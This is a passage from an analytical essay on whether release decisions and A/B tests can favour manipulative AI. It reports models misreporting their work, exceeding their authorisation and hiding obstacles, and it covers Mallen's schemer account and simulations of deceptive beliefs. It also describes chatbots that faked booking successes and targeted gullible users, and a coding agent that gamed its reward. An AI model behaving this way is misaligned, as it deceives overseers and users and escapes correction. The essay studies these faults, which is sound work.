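In September 2026 OpenAI rejected a finished version for failing tests of this kind. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was due for release in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done, and it tended to do more than it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on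 either count.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was nonetheless less prone than its predecessor to what OpenAI calls laziness, the habit of stopping before a task is finished. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles and also stay within its limits. User metrics could produce this kind of correlated shift, since customers like an agent that finishes the job. The reports don't show whether training for persistence caused the other faults, and OpenAI said it would investigate.

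It is encouraging that, unlike with HH, OpenAI had measurements of the fault, not just testers' impressions, and gave up a planned release. But the circumstances were unusual. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several break-ins by OpenAI's agents over the previous months, including one at the AI company Hugging Face, and the company was publicly calling for slower development. OpenAI may be less willing to reject a popular version over a small rise in flattery.

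A test can also check these faults against a record. If an agent claims to have run a program, a tester can confirm it in the logs, whereas no comparable record exists for whether a compliment was deserved. Misreporting work can still count as manipulation as defined here if it leads people to rate the work more highly than they would if they knew the truth.

GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a good test result may not carry over to the next version. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed partly because it exceeded its authorisation. Either the update partly undid the improvement or the first test didn't cover the situations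 in which GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved.

Rejecting a version doesn't remove everything that produced it. Engadget reports that OpenAI plans to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI also kept releasing models in the 6.1 series, introducing the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, a day after the news about Astra, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

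The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI had meanwhile worked on stronger safeguards and had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's summary of the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it and the smaller model released with it were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

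OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which presumably covers the model's failure to mention obstacles. This fault is close to the inaccurate reporting that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 may well be much better than the rejected version, but on this point it is worse than the version already on sale. OpenAI measured the fault, disclosed it and released the model anyway. Counter-selection at OpenAI therefore works as a threshold, and a fault that stays below it can survive or even grow from one version to the next.

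### Versions that are good at passing

A more general objection is that tests select for whatever passes them, including manipulation that they miss. The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen makes a version of this objection in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. He treats a model as a collection of tendencies that gain influence when the behaviour they cause gets them kept. Reinforcement learning favours tendencies that earn reward. Developers then inspect the resulting model, decide whether to release it and adjust the training if they don't like what they find.

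Mallen thinks that testing before release usually helps, because the behaviour that earns the most reward in training is often the behaviour that looks worst in testing. For example, developers can openly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward will accept, and the developers will know not to release it.

The same inspection would miss a model that is trying to get released, because it would turn down the reward to avoid revealing its aim. Mallen calls one kind of such model a schemer. It has some further goal that it can pursue only after release, so it has a reason to behave well until then. If developers can't reliably identify schemers, repeated inspection and rejection could favour them. He adds that a schemer might still fail because it lacks skill or because developers can examine its internal workings. Developers who keep seeing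 the same fault may also end up training the model on something very close to their own test, and so teach it to behave well only when tested.

Most of the manipulation discussed so far needs no such plan. A version that flatters people only after the fortieth message will pass a test of short conversations whether or not it has any goals. Suppose that out of 100 candidates, 80 don't manipulate anyone, 18 manipulate openly and 2 manipulate in ways the test can't detect. The test passes 90 per cent of the harmless and the undetectable candidates and 10 per cent of the open manipulators. On average 75.6 candidates pass, and 3.6 of them are manipulative. The test is well worth having because it cuts the manipulative share from 20 per cent to under 5, but the undetectable share rises slightly, from 2 per cent to 2.4.

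The rise is larger when most candidates are bad. If there are 10 harmless candidates, 88 open manipulators and 2 undetectable ones, the undetectable ones make up about 9 per cent of those that pass. Testing doesn't create undetectable manipulation in either case, but repeating the tests won't remove it. If successors inherit it and users respond well to it, the A/B test can then increase it with nothing to counteract the increase.

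*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this process over many generations. Each simulated model is a set of beliefs, and each belief has an alignment signal, which is how good it looks on a test, and a true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. Models whose beliefs score well on the test are more likely to become parents of the next generation. A setting called β controls how strongly the test score affects this choice of parents, and true value has no effect on it.

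If signal and value follow a bell curve in two dimensions with correlation ρ, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The quality of the test, measured by its correlation with true value (ρ), mattered a great deal. Before selection, the share of manipulative versions was 25 per cent when ρ was 0, about 10 per cent when ρ was 0.8 and zero when ρ was 1. After selection, the share averaged 34.7 per cent when ρ was 0 and zero when ρ was 1.

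When children were exact copies of their parents, the strength of selection hardly affected the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19.0 and 21.4 per cent over the range of β that Eicher tried. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner. As with best-of-n, selection couldn't produce a model better than the best one in the starting population. Mutation, which replaces some of a child's beliefs with random new ones, made more difference. Under equally strong selection, the final test score was about 0.70 without mutation and 0.96 with it. With mutation, average true value was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection.

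In another set of runs, beliefs came from three clusters: a benign one, a neutral one with a weak signal, and a deceptive one. When 10 per cent of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8 per cent of the final population. The actual rise was smaller than the difference between these figures, because neutral-cluster beliefs with a negative value and a positive signal also count as deceptive, so the starting share was above 10 per cent. When half of all beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final share was 55.3 per cent, a much smaller increase.

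The set-up also explains part of the result. Eicher gave the benign and deceptive clusters the same average signal, so the test couldn't distinguish them and mainly removed neutral beliefs that scored poorly. A real test for manipulation should be better at separating deceptive beliefs from benign ones.

Eicher then tried several remedies. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs didn't help on its own and slightly lowered true value. An evaluator that gradually got better at recognising value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Combining the two with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value. Test scores didn't change significantly, although they are listed among the improvements in the paper's conclusion. Eicher didn't try the remedies in pairs, so the simulation can't show whether all three were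 necessary.

A simulation this abstract can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions and which assumptions matter. The ones that matter here are the correlation between the test and true value, and the supply of new variation. The simulation can't show how large either effect really is, because no one has measured a language model's "beliefs" in these terms. Its assumption that harm never affects survival is wrong for a version like HH, whose flattery provoked complaints, but much closer to the truth for manipulation that neither testers nor users notice.

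## How version selection compares with gradient training

The main argument for calling version selection negligible is that pre-release tests and A/B tests act on finished models, after training has determined most of their behaviour. Gradient training makes far more updates than version selection, uses far more information about what scores well, and can change one behaviour without changing others.

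### Counting updates and bits

If a company ships five updates a year and chooses each from four candidates, each choice provides at most 2 bits of information, for a total of at most 10 bits a year. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. That makes 5.3 million episodes, or complete attempts that each earn one score.

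Thinking Machines, an AI company, estimates that each training episode provides roughly one bit of information, because the score is the only feedback. By that estimate, DeepSeek's run provided about 5.3 million bits, some 500,000 times as many as a year of releases. Thinking Machines' own run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, provided about 320,000 bits.

One bit is the most that a pass-or-fail score can carry. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that training reaches this maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the score carries

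−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90 per cent and 0.08 at 99 per cent, since a result that everyone expects teaches little.

Ord's main comparison is with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. He estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of the process. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens or more before it receives a single bit.

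| Process | Scored events | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at the scale of GPT-4 | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million episodes | 5.3 million |
| Thinking Machines' mathematics run | 320,000 episodes | 320,000 |
| A year of releases, best of four each time | 5 choices | 10 |

The table gives reason to doubt the argument that version selection must be weak because it supplies far fewer bits than gradient training. Reinforcement learning supplies several million times fewer bits than pretraining, yet it turned models that predict text into models that solve olympiad problems. Ord also warns that his figures are upper bounds and that the value of a bit depends on what it is about.

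### Why bits don't measure harm

Bits measure how narrowly a process can specify an outcome. A 10-bit choice can pick one possibility out of 1,024, but bits don't measure how much the possibilities differ. Deciding whether to remove a safety penalty and deciding whether to call the product 4.1 or 4.2 each take one bit.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model reached 91 per cent on a benchmark of school arithmetic after reinforcement learning that adjusted only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. Finding those numbers took many more than 208 scored attempts, so the result doesn't mean that 208 yes-or-no choices would have been enough. But it does show that the difference between a model that does something reliably and one that doesn't can be described in very few bits, if pretraining has already supplied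 most of the ability.

The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation that its author labels speculative. Most of what pretraining teaches about the next token has no bearing on whether the model completes a task, whereas every bit from reinforcement learning is about task completion. A few of these bits can therefore be very effective at changing a model slightly, but they can't create an ability from nothing, which is why reinforcement learning needs a strong model to start from.

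Version selection has the same limit, but more severely, because it provides even fewer bits of information. However, any model trained on internet text can easily produce flattery, so this limit gives little protection against it.

The data also contain far more information than a release decision uses. If a company tests four candidates on 100,000 users each and about 31 per cent of them return daily, it collects some 360,000 bits about what users do. The release decision keeps at most 2 bits, which identify the winner.

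### Which behaviour gets the credit

Gradient training wastes less of its data because it can work out which changes to the model would make a well-scored answer more likely. In its simplest form, the update to the weights θ after an answer y to a conversation x is

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

where R is the answer's score, b is the average score of other answers to the same prompt, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives this answer, and α sets the size of the step. The last factor contains one number for each weight, which records how changing that weight would change the probability of the answer. If the answer scored above average, the update makes it more likely, and if it scored below average, less likely.

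This is still a crude way to assign credit, because the same R applies to the whole answer. A single update can't separate the user's reaction to the opening compliment from their reaction to the working code. Thousands of updates can, because some answers have good code without a compliment and others have a compliment without good code. A company choosing among four finished versions has far fewer combinations to compare. If the most flattering version also writes the best code, the company has to accept or reject both traits together.

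Gradient training can also teach a model to use a behaviour in particular situations, since each update changes the probability of an answer given a particular conversation. An A/B test compares averages over all users, and a tactic that works on 2 per cent of them barely changes the average, as the earlier illustration showed. In training, the same tactic gets a high score in the conversations where it works.

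### Williams and colleagues' experiments

The 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues remain the clearest demonstration of this. They used four settings. In the first, users of a therapy chatbot wanted support for harmful wishes. In the second, a chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. In the fourth, they asked politically loaded questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and smaller models played the users and gave approval or disapproval.

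In each round of training, the chatbot talked to simulated users, an algorithm picked out conversations with especially good or bad feedback, and the chatbot trained on those before starting the next round. At first, the researchers assumed that all users would reward harmful behaviour. The therapy chatbot came to encourage violence and drug use, the political one agreed with even the most extreme views, and the advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to put users off the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

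Real users wouldn't all reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also ran the experiment mentioned at the outset, in which only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. They gave those users backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave the others backgrounds that implied independence. The chatbot still targeted the susceptible users when the backgrounds offered a cue other than gullibility.

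Standard tests missed both targeted and untargeted harm. Even models trained on users who all rewarded harm often scored no worse than before on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark. When the harm is targeted, a general benchmark is unlikely to include the cues that trigger it.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up three-quarters of the data, it reduced the harm only a little but improved the benchmark scores, which is arguably worse than having no effect. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the training conversations and remove the harmful ones. This often helped, but in the booking setting it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings and left it steering people away from them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

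When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. They doubt that such reasoning shows how the model reached its answer, so this is weak evidence of intent. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

All of these models are small and old, and no real people took part in the experiments. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setting is unrealistic, because the simulated users who took the harmful step always had a good experience. When they tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase. The experiments show that gradient training can produce targeted manipulation when a few users reward it and the model can recognise them, but not how often real users would reward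 it.

### Users the model can't tell apart

The condition about recognising users matters a great deal. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model couldn't see which users these were, and their opening messages gave few clues. Training was short, at 12,800 conversations over 100 steps, with four conversations for each of 32 users per step. The researchers varied the share of users seeking validation from none to half and kept everything else the same.

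They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues also used, half of them by people the forum had judged to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers didn't change this figure. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 or 4 points, depending on which model judged the replies. This implies a rise of at least 15 points when half are validation-seekers.

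Zhang and colleagues asked whether the model had become worse at telling who was at fault or had simply become readier to take the poster's side. Signal-detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of blameless posters whom the model supports, F is the share of at-fault posters whom it supports, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well the model distinguishes them, and

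c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

measures how reluctant it is to support anyone. Raising the share of validation-seekers from none to half lowered c by 0.46 and slightly raised d′. The model could still tell who was at fault, but it supported everyone more often. Posters who asked it to be honest and tell them directly if they were wrong got almost no protection. Its support for at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they made that request and by 13 when they didn't.

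When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, it behaved more like Williams and colleagues' chatbots. It almost always supported posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. A chatbot that remembers past conversations would presumably fall between a model that sees the user's goal and one that doesn't, since it has some evidence about what each person wants.

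A model that supports everybody a little more often shifts the average in an A/B test, so version selection can favour it. Candidate versions can differ in how often they give support even when the company hasn't varied anything on purpose. Two runs in which half the posters were validation-seekers differed only in their random seed, the number that initialises a program's random choices, yet they raised the model's support for honest-minded posters who were at fault by 10.6 and 20.9 points.

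The study used one main model and one family of simulated users. Those users spoke Chinese in training, while the Reddit posts were in English. The researchers also examined models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. Five of the six they could assess were more supportive than their base models toward at-fault posters who asked for honesty, but those models differ from their bases in many ways. As in the earlier work, standard sycophancy tests barely registered the change.

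### One choice, a million training examples

A decision to release a model usually also determines which recipe the company has reason to use again, including the training data and the weight given to each reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually clear example from Meta.

Users of Meta's chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each run took about 10,000 steps with 128 examples per step, for a total of about 1.3 million examples.

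In a live A/B test, the version trained with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the one with no weight. The version with a weight of 0.3 received 28 per cent more, and its tone was noticeably bubblier. Too much weight on hearts also produced stock endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and the versions trained for hearts scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues thought 0.1 struck the better balance, but a company that released whichever version won the A/B test would have chosen 0.3.

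Choosing one of three versions conveys at most 1.6 bits of information, but in this case the choice determines what more than a million training examples push the model towards. The effect of the choice depends on how different training has made the candidates, and the small number of bits doesn't limit that difference.

The Price equation from the discussion of inheritance can divide the increase in hearts between training and selection. If the hearts received by the version with no weight are scaled to 100, the three candidates average about 113 and the winner has 128. Training for hearts therefore raised the average candidate by about 13 points, and choosing the top one added about 15, slightly more than half of the total increase. Selection could add this much only because training had made the candidates differ, so a different set of weights would have given a different split.

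The training recipe for a winning model can also carry over to its successors. If a weight of 0.3 does well in one A/B test, engineers may start the next round at 0.3 and try 0.5. This setting has an inheritance of nearly 1 even if engineers train every successor from scratch.

Han and colleagues suggest also using their reward model to predict user approval of new versions. Across ten earlier versions, none trained directly for hearts, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the later change in hearts from users. A company could therefore rank candidates without showing them to anyone, and rank a hundred about as easily as four. They recommend using the score only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The score would also become less trustworthy once candidates had been trained against it.

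### The case for blaming training

A defender of the original argument can cite this leverage as evidence, because all of it comes from training. If a release decision does harm only by choosing a harmful training reward, the harm depends on that reward. Without the weight on hearts, the three Llama candidates would be the same model. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained didn't become more lenient when the simulated users included no validation-seekers. If OpenAI had never trained on thumbs-up ratings, the candidates in its A/B test might have flattered people much less, whichever one had won.

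On this view, someone who wants less manipulation should work on the training objective. It is written down, engineers can change it before a run, and the change affects every candidate. If training still rewards approval, reforming the A/B test would leave a company choosing among versions that flatter users. I find no good reply to this when the manipulation comes from a reward the company knows about, as it does in all the experiments above.

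Removing approval from training is harder than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulated user's emotional reaction with a general quality rating of the whole conversation. The rating model wasn't told what the user wanted, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. When the share of validation-seekers rose from zero to half, support for at-fault posters who asked for honesty still rose by 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The rated conversations included users' reactions, which were probably enough to carry their preference into the score.

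A company may also choose the new objective by A/B test. Suppose it drops every reward based on approval, tries several ways of rewarding accuracy and clarity, and keeps whichever brings the most users back. If some of those rewards happen to produce a more flattering model, user approval can again influence which model is released. Changing the objective removes the harm only if the company doesn't use the same user response to choose the new one.

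A release decision can specify only a negligible amount about a model, but its effects are not always negligible. Choosing among candidates with nearly identical training can change little, but when their training recipes differ in how much they reward approval, one choice can matter as much as anything else the engineers do that year.

### Thirty random copies, a thousand times

Gradients aren't essential for shaping a large model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models without computing any, using a method that looks a good deal like version selection. They made 30 copies of a model, added a little random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then moved the original towards the copies that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

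θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + α (1/N) Σ Zₙ εₙ

Here N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise added to copy n, and Zₙ is how many standard deviations its score was above or below the average of the 30. The process then repeated from the new weights.

The method can work even if no single random change is useful. For small noise of size σ, a copy's score is approximately R(θ) + σ ε · g, where ε is the copy's random noise and g is the gradient that ordinary training would have computed. Multiplying each score by its noise and averaging over many copies cancels the irrelevant parts and leaves something proportional to g. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also describes evolution strategies as approximating a gradient with random changes.

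Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 31 per cent correct to 67 per cent, while standard reinforcement learning raised it to between 53 and 55 per cent. In another experiment, they rewarded short answers. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers penalised the model for straying from the original, but evolution strategies didn't. Qiu and colleagues think this is because evolution strategies favour regions of weights where many neighbouring models do well, and a cheat usually works only at one point. This single test of brevity is weak evidence that evolution strategies lead to less cheating in general.

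A later paper, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), found evolutionary strategies within 3 to 4 percentage points of reinforcement learning, without the large lead that Qiu and colleagues had reported. It also reported that the method caused models to lose abilities they had already learned.

Even so, 30 copies is very few for a model with billions of weights, compared with the 10,000 or more that earlier work used for far smaller models. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that the number needed depends largely on how finely the reward distinguishes the copies. If two copies answer the same number of questions correctly, comparing them does not show which is better. A company's A/B test on 100,000 users can detect small differences between versions, so having few candidates does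 not by itself make version selection weak.

Selection among released versions lacks repetition. The experiments on brevity ran for 1,000 rounds and scored 30,000 models. A company that releases five updates a year would need 200 years to complete as many rounds. The experimental method also uses all 30 scores in each round, including the bad ones, and passes every change on exactly. An ordinary release decision uses only the winner's identity, and the next version may keep little of what made the previous one win.

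### A new version every five hours

Some companies do repeat the cycle quickly. Cursor, which makes a coding program, trains its models on users' responses to them. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that training must use responses to the current model, so Cursor deploys a new checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) and collects the data for the next step within 1.5 to 2 hours.

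They give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25 per cent. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted 28 per cent more of those it made. A reward from users can thus make a product less pushy, if the company attaches a cost to bothering them.

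*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process at Cursor for Composer, its coding agent. The company collects billions of tokens of use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs a set of tests. If nothing has got significantly worse, it releases the new version. It can do this as often as every five hours, which would be about 1,750 versions a year.

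Composer gamed the reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits was falling steeply before Cursor changed the reward. Neither habit is clearly manipulation, although needless questions do shift work onto the user to protect a score.

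Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is harder to sustain with live users, because a response that passes a benchmark may not satisfy people with work to do, and every attempt shows the company a problem it can fix. That is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't. But by their own account, the company's monitoring, rather than users, caught the clarifying questions. Someone who gets a flattering answer has even less reason to report a fault. Gaming can also arise without live users. Cursor reports that large-scale training on artificial coding tasks led to unexpected cases in a later model, Composer 2.5.

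Each of these checkpoints counts as a version here because Cursor releases it as a product. The premise that developers choose among a handful of versions a few times a year therefore doesn't hold for Cursor. Yet the extra versions add little ordinary selection, because Cursor computes the next version from people's responses instead of building several candidates and seeing which one they like. It uses the tests before release only to decide whether to release that version. Even if half the checkpoints failed, that decision would supply one bit of information every five hours, while the gradient step draws on billions of tokens.

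The two processes still differ in which user responses they can use. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so training misses the slow effects on return visits that an A/B test can reward. Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, where users would respond less often and to the whole outcome. This would bring training closer to what an A/B test measures. Cursor is also exploring models trained on the responses of particular organisations. A faulty reward at just one organisation might barely change Cursor's overall figures.

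## Fine-tunes and system prompts chosen by users and operators

A shop can change how its website's chatbot sells without waiting for a new model version. It can write a pushier system prompt in an afternoon or download someone else's fine-tune. If every such choice counts, the relevant population includes millions of variants instead of a handful. Whether selection acts on them depends on who creates them, what people copy, what determines which ones last, and whether that criterion could reward manipulation.

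### Counting the variants

The largest public collection of models is on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to use and alter. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gathers records of 1.86 million models and uses the links between them to draw family trees.

That total is much larger than the number of chatbots people could choose from. It includes image models, and the most downloaded model detects explicit pictures. Many others are quantizations, compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware and should behave much like the original. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the 18 derived directly from it, 13 were quantizations and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the 18 had derivatives of their own.

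A fine-tune starts with its parent's weights, and so with all of its behaviour, but developers then change it quickly. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same model usually resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, as would be expected if developers tend to make the same changes. For instance, licences become more permissive and multilingual models become English-only. Much of the change in these families probably comes from what developers do to a model after choosing it, which is the transmission term in the Price equation. But the comparison covers published details such as licence, language and task, and a model could keep or lose a tendency to flatter users without any of these changing.

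On Hugging Face, a model survives mainly by attracting downloads and further fine-tuning. People usually download a model before they have talked to it much, so downloads depend more directly on reputation than on manipulation. But anyone who wants to avoid a manipulative fine-tune has little information, because a third of the models have no written description and a fine-tune's description tends to be shorter than its parent model's.

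Far more people can write a prompt than can fine-tune a model. On Character.AI, users create characters for other users to talk to. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) covers just over 3 million characters collected between July 2024 and January 2025. The dataset includes at most five characters from each creator and no private ones, so the true total was higher.

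Most of these characters have hardly any influence. The median character had 373 chats and one like, while the most popular 1.6 per cent, about 48,000 characters, accounted for over 80 per cent of all chats. Only a third had a long description, and only 4 per cent had a definition, the field with room for detailed instructions. Characters with neither had little more than a name and an opening line from their creator, so nearly all of their behaviour came from Character.AI's model.

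There is no comparable count of the system prompts that businesses write, because most are private.

| Variants | Who varies them | What others copy | What decides survival | Could that reward manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fine-tunes | Developers | Weights | Downloads and reputation | Only weakly |
| Characters on companion platforms | Users | Themes and opening lines | Chats and followers | Yes, if it brings people back |
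| Models submitted to Chai, a companion app | Outside developers | Whatever raised the score | Users' preferences between replies | Yes, if it pleases people at once |
| Custom assistants and business prompts | Individuals and businesses | Shared templates | Sales, cost and finished work | Yes, where sales are the measure |

### Popular characters

The fourth most popular character Lee and Joseph found was "Alice the Bully", with 259 million chats. She opens by bumping into the user on purpose and calling them a dweeb. Difficult boyfriends and husbands were among the most popular themes, and in some of these stories the user has to win the love of a toxic partner. When two annotators read a sample of opening lines, they judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 43 per cent of their answers and more powerful in 17 per cent.

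These figures don't establish that controlling characters attract more users. The annotators' figures cover what creators write, whether or not anyone uses it. Fame also explains a lot of the popularity, since six of the ten most popular characters come from games or animated series. A proper test would compare similarly famous characters that differ in how controlling they are, and no such study seems to exist.

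*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) ran simulated users with nine personalities through 25 scenarios on Character.AI. It tested one boyfriend and one girlfriend character, and sensibly excluded characters such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully" to avoid inflating the rate of harm. Nearly half of the replies were emotionally neutral, and another 15 per cent were caring. These results are some evidence about ordinary partner characters, but they can't show whether the toxic ones do better.

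It is also not obvious that a fictional bully manipulates anyone, since the user can read the character's name before starting. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes a character type called the "Dark Soul", which supports angsty emotional play with morally complicated stories. Lee and Joseph compare the difficult boyfriends to romance fiction. Someone who enjoys such a story knows roughly what they are getting.

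A character that seems supportive may be a bigger worry. One called "Psychologist" had 197 million chats, and users can't tell from its short greeting how it will treat a lonely person after a month. De Freitas and colleagues found emotional pressure in 26.5 per cent of Character.AI's replies to a goodbye, but they didn't examine whether the characters that applied it were more popular. If most creators write only a name and a greeting, the pressure may come largely from the model that all the characters share, and so wouldn't give any character an advantage over another.

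### Chai's experiments

Chai is probably the closest thing to a real experiment in choosing among large numbers of chatbots. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, its founder, William Beauchamp, says he spent his evenings writing bots that gave people news or recipes, and nobody wanted them. Then his sister wrote a therapist bot. The next day the app had 20 active users, who had spent an average of 20 minutes on it. He decided that people wanted company more than information, and noticed that they loved getting compliments from an AI. So he chose what kind of product Chai would become by comparing how much people used a few bots.

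*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company began to optimise for engagement more systematically. The researchers added a filter to a chatbot with 6 billion parameters. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and a smaller model chose which one to show. They had trained the smaller model on users' behaviour, such as whether people kept writing or asked for a different reply. In one experiment, they gave different filters to separate groups of new users and compared these groups over 30 days with a group that had no filter.

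| What the filter predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the filters, the one designed only to keep the conversation going produced the longest conversations but the lowest retention. This fits the earlier evidence that a chatbot can delay someone's goodbye while making them more inclined to quit the app. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure manipulation, and better storytelling could explain every gain in the table. In other tests, with more data, filters lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent.

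One of their experiments separates the effect of the filter from that of choosing a different model. Chai's own fine-tune and an outside one, Pygmalion, were both based on GPT-J. Switching to Pygmalion lengthened conversations by 16.4 per cent, adding the filter to Chai's model lengthened them by 36.9 per cent, and doing both lengthened them by 54.3 per cent. The combined effect is close to the sum of the two separate effects, and the filter's effect is a little over twice that of the switch.

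Even 16 per cent overstates the effect of choosing, because it is the difference between the better model and the worse one. Choosing the better model gains about 8 per cent over picking between them at random, which is still a large effect for a single choice between two fine-tunes.

*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared whole models on Chai for 30 days. Each of three small models held users' attention less well than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. But when Chai picked one of the three at random to write each reply, the mixture did better than GPT-3.5. One of the small models, Vicuna, retained users poorly at first but lost them more slowly than the others, so a company that judged it after a day or two would have underrated it.

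If a model that flatters people is selected as one of three in a mixture, it produces only about a third of the replies, though its flattery can influence the other models because they read the conversation so far. A company that mixes models also has less reason to drop the second-best model.

### A competition with thousands of models

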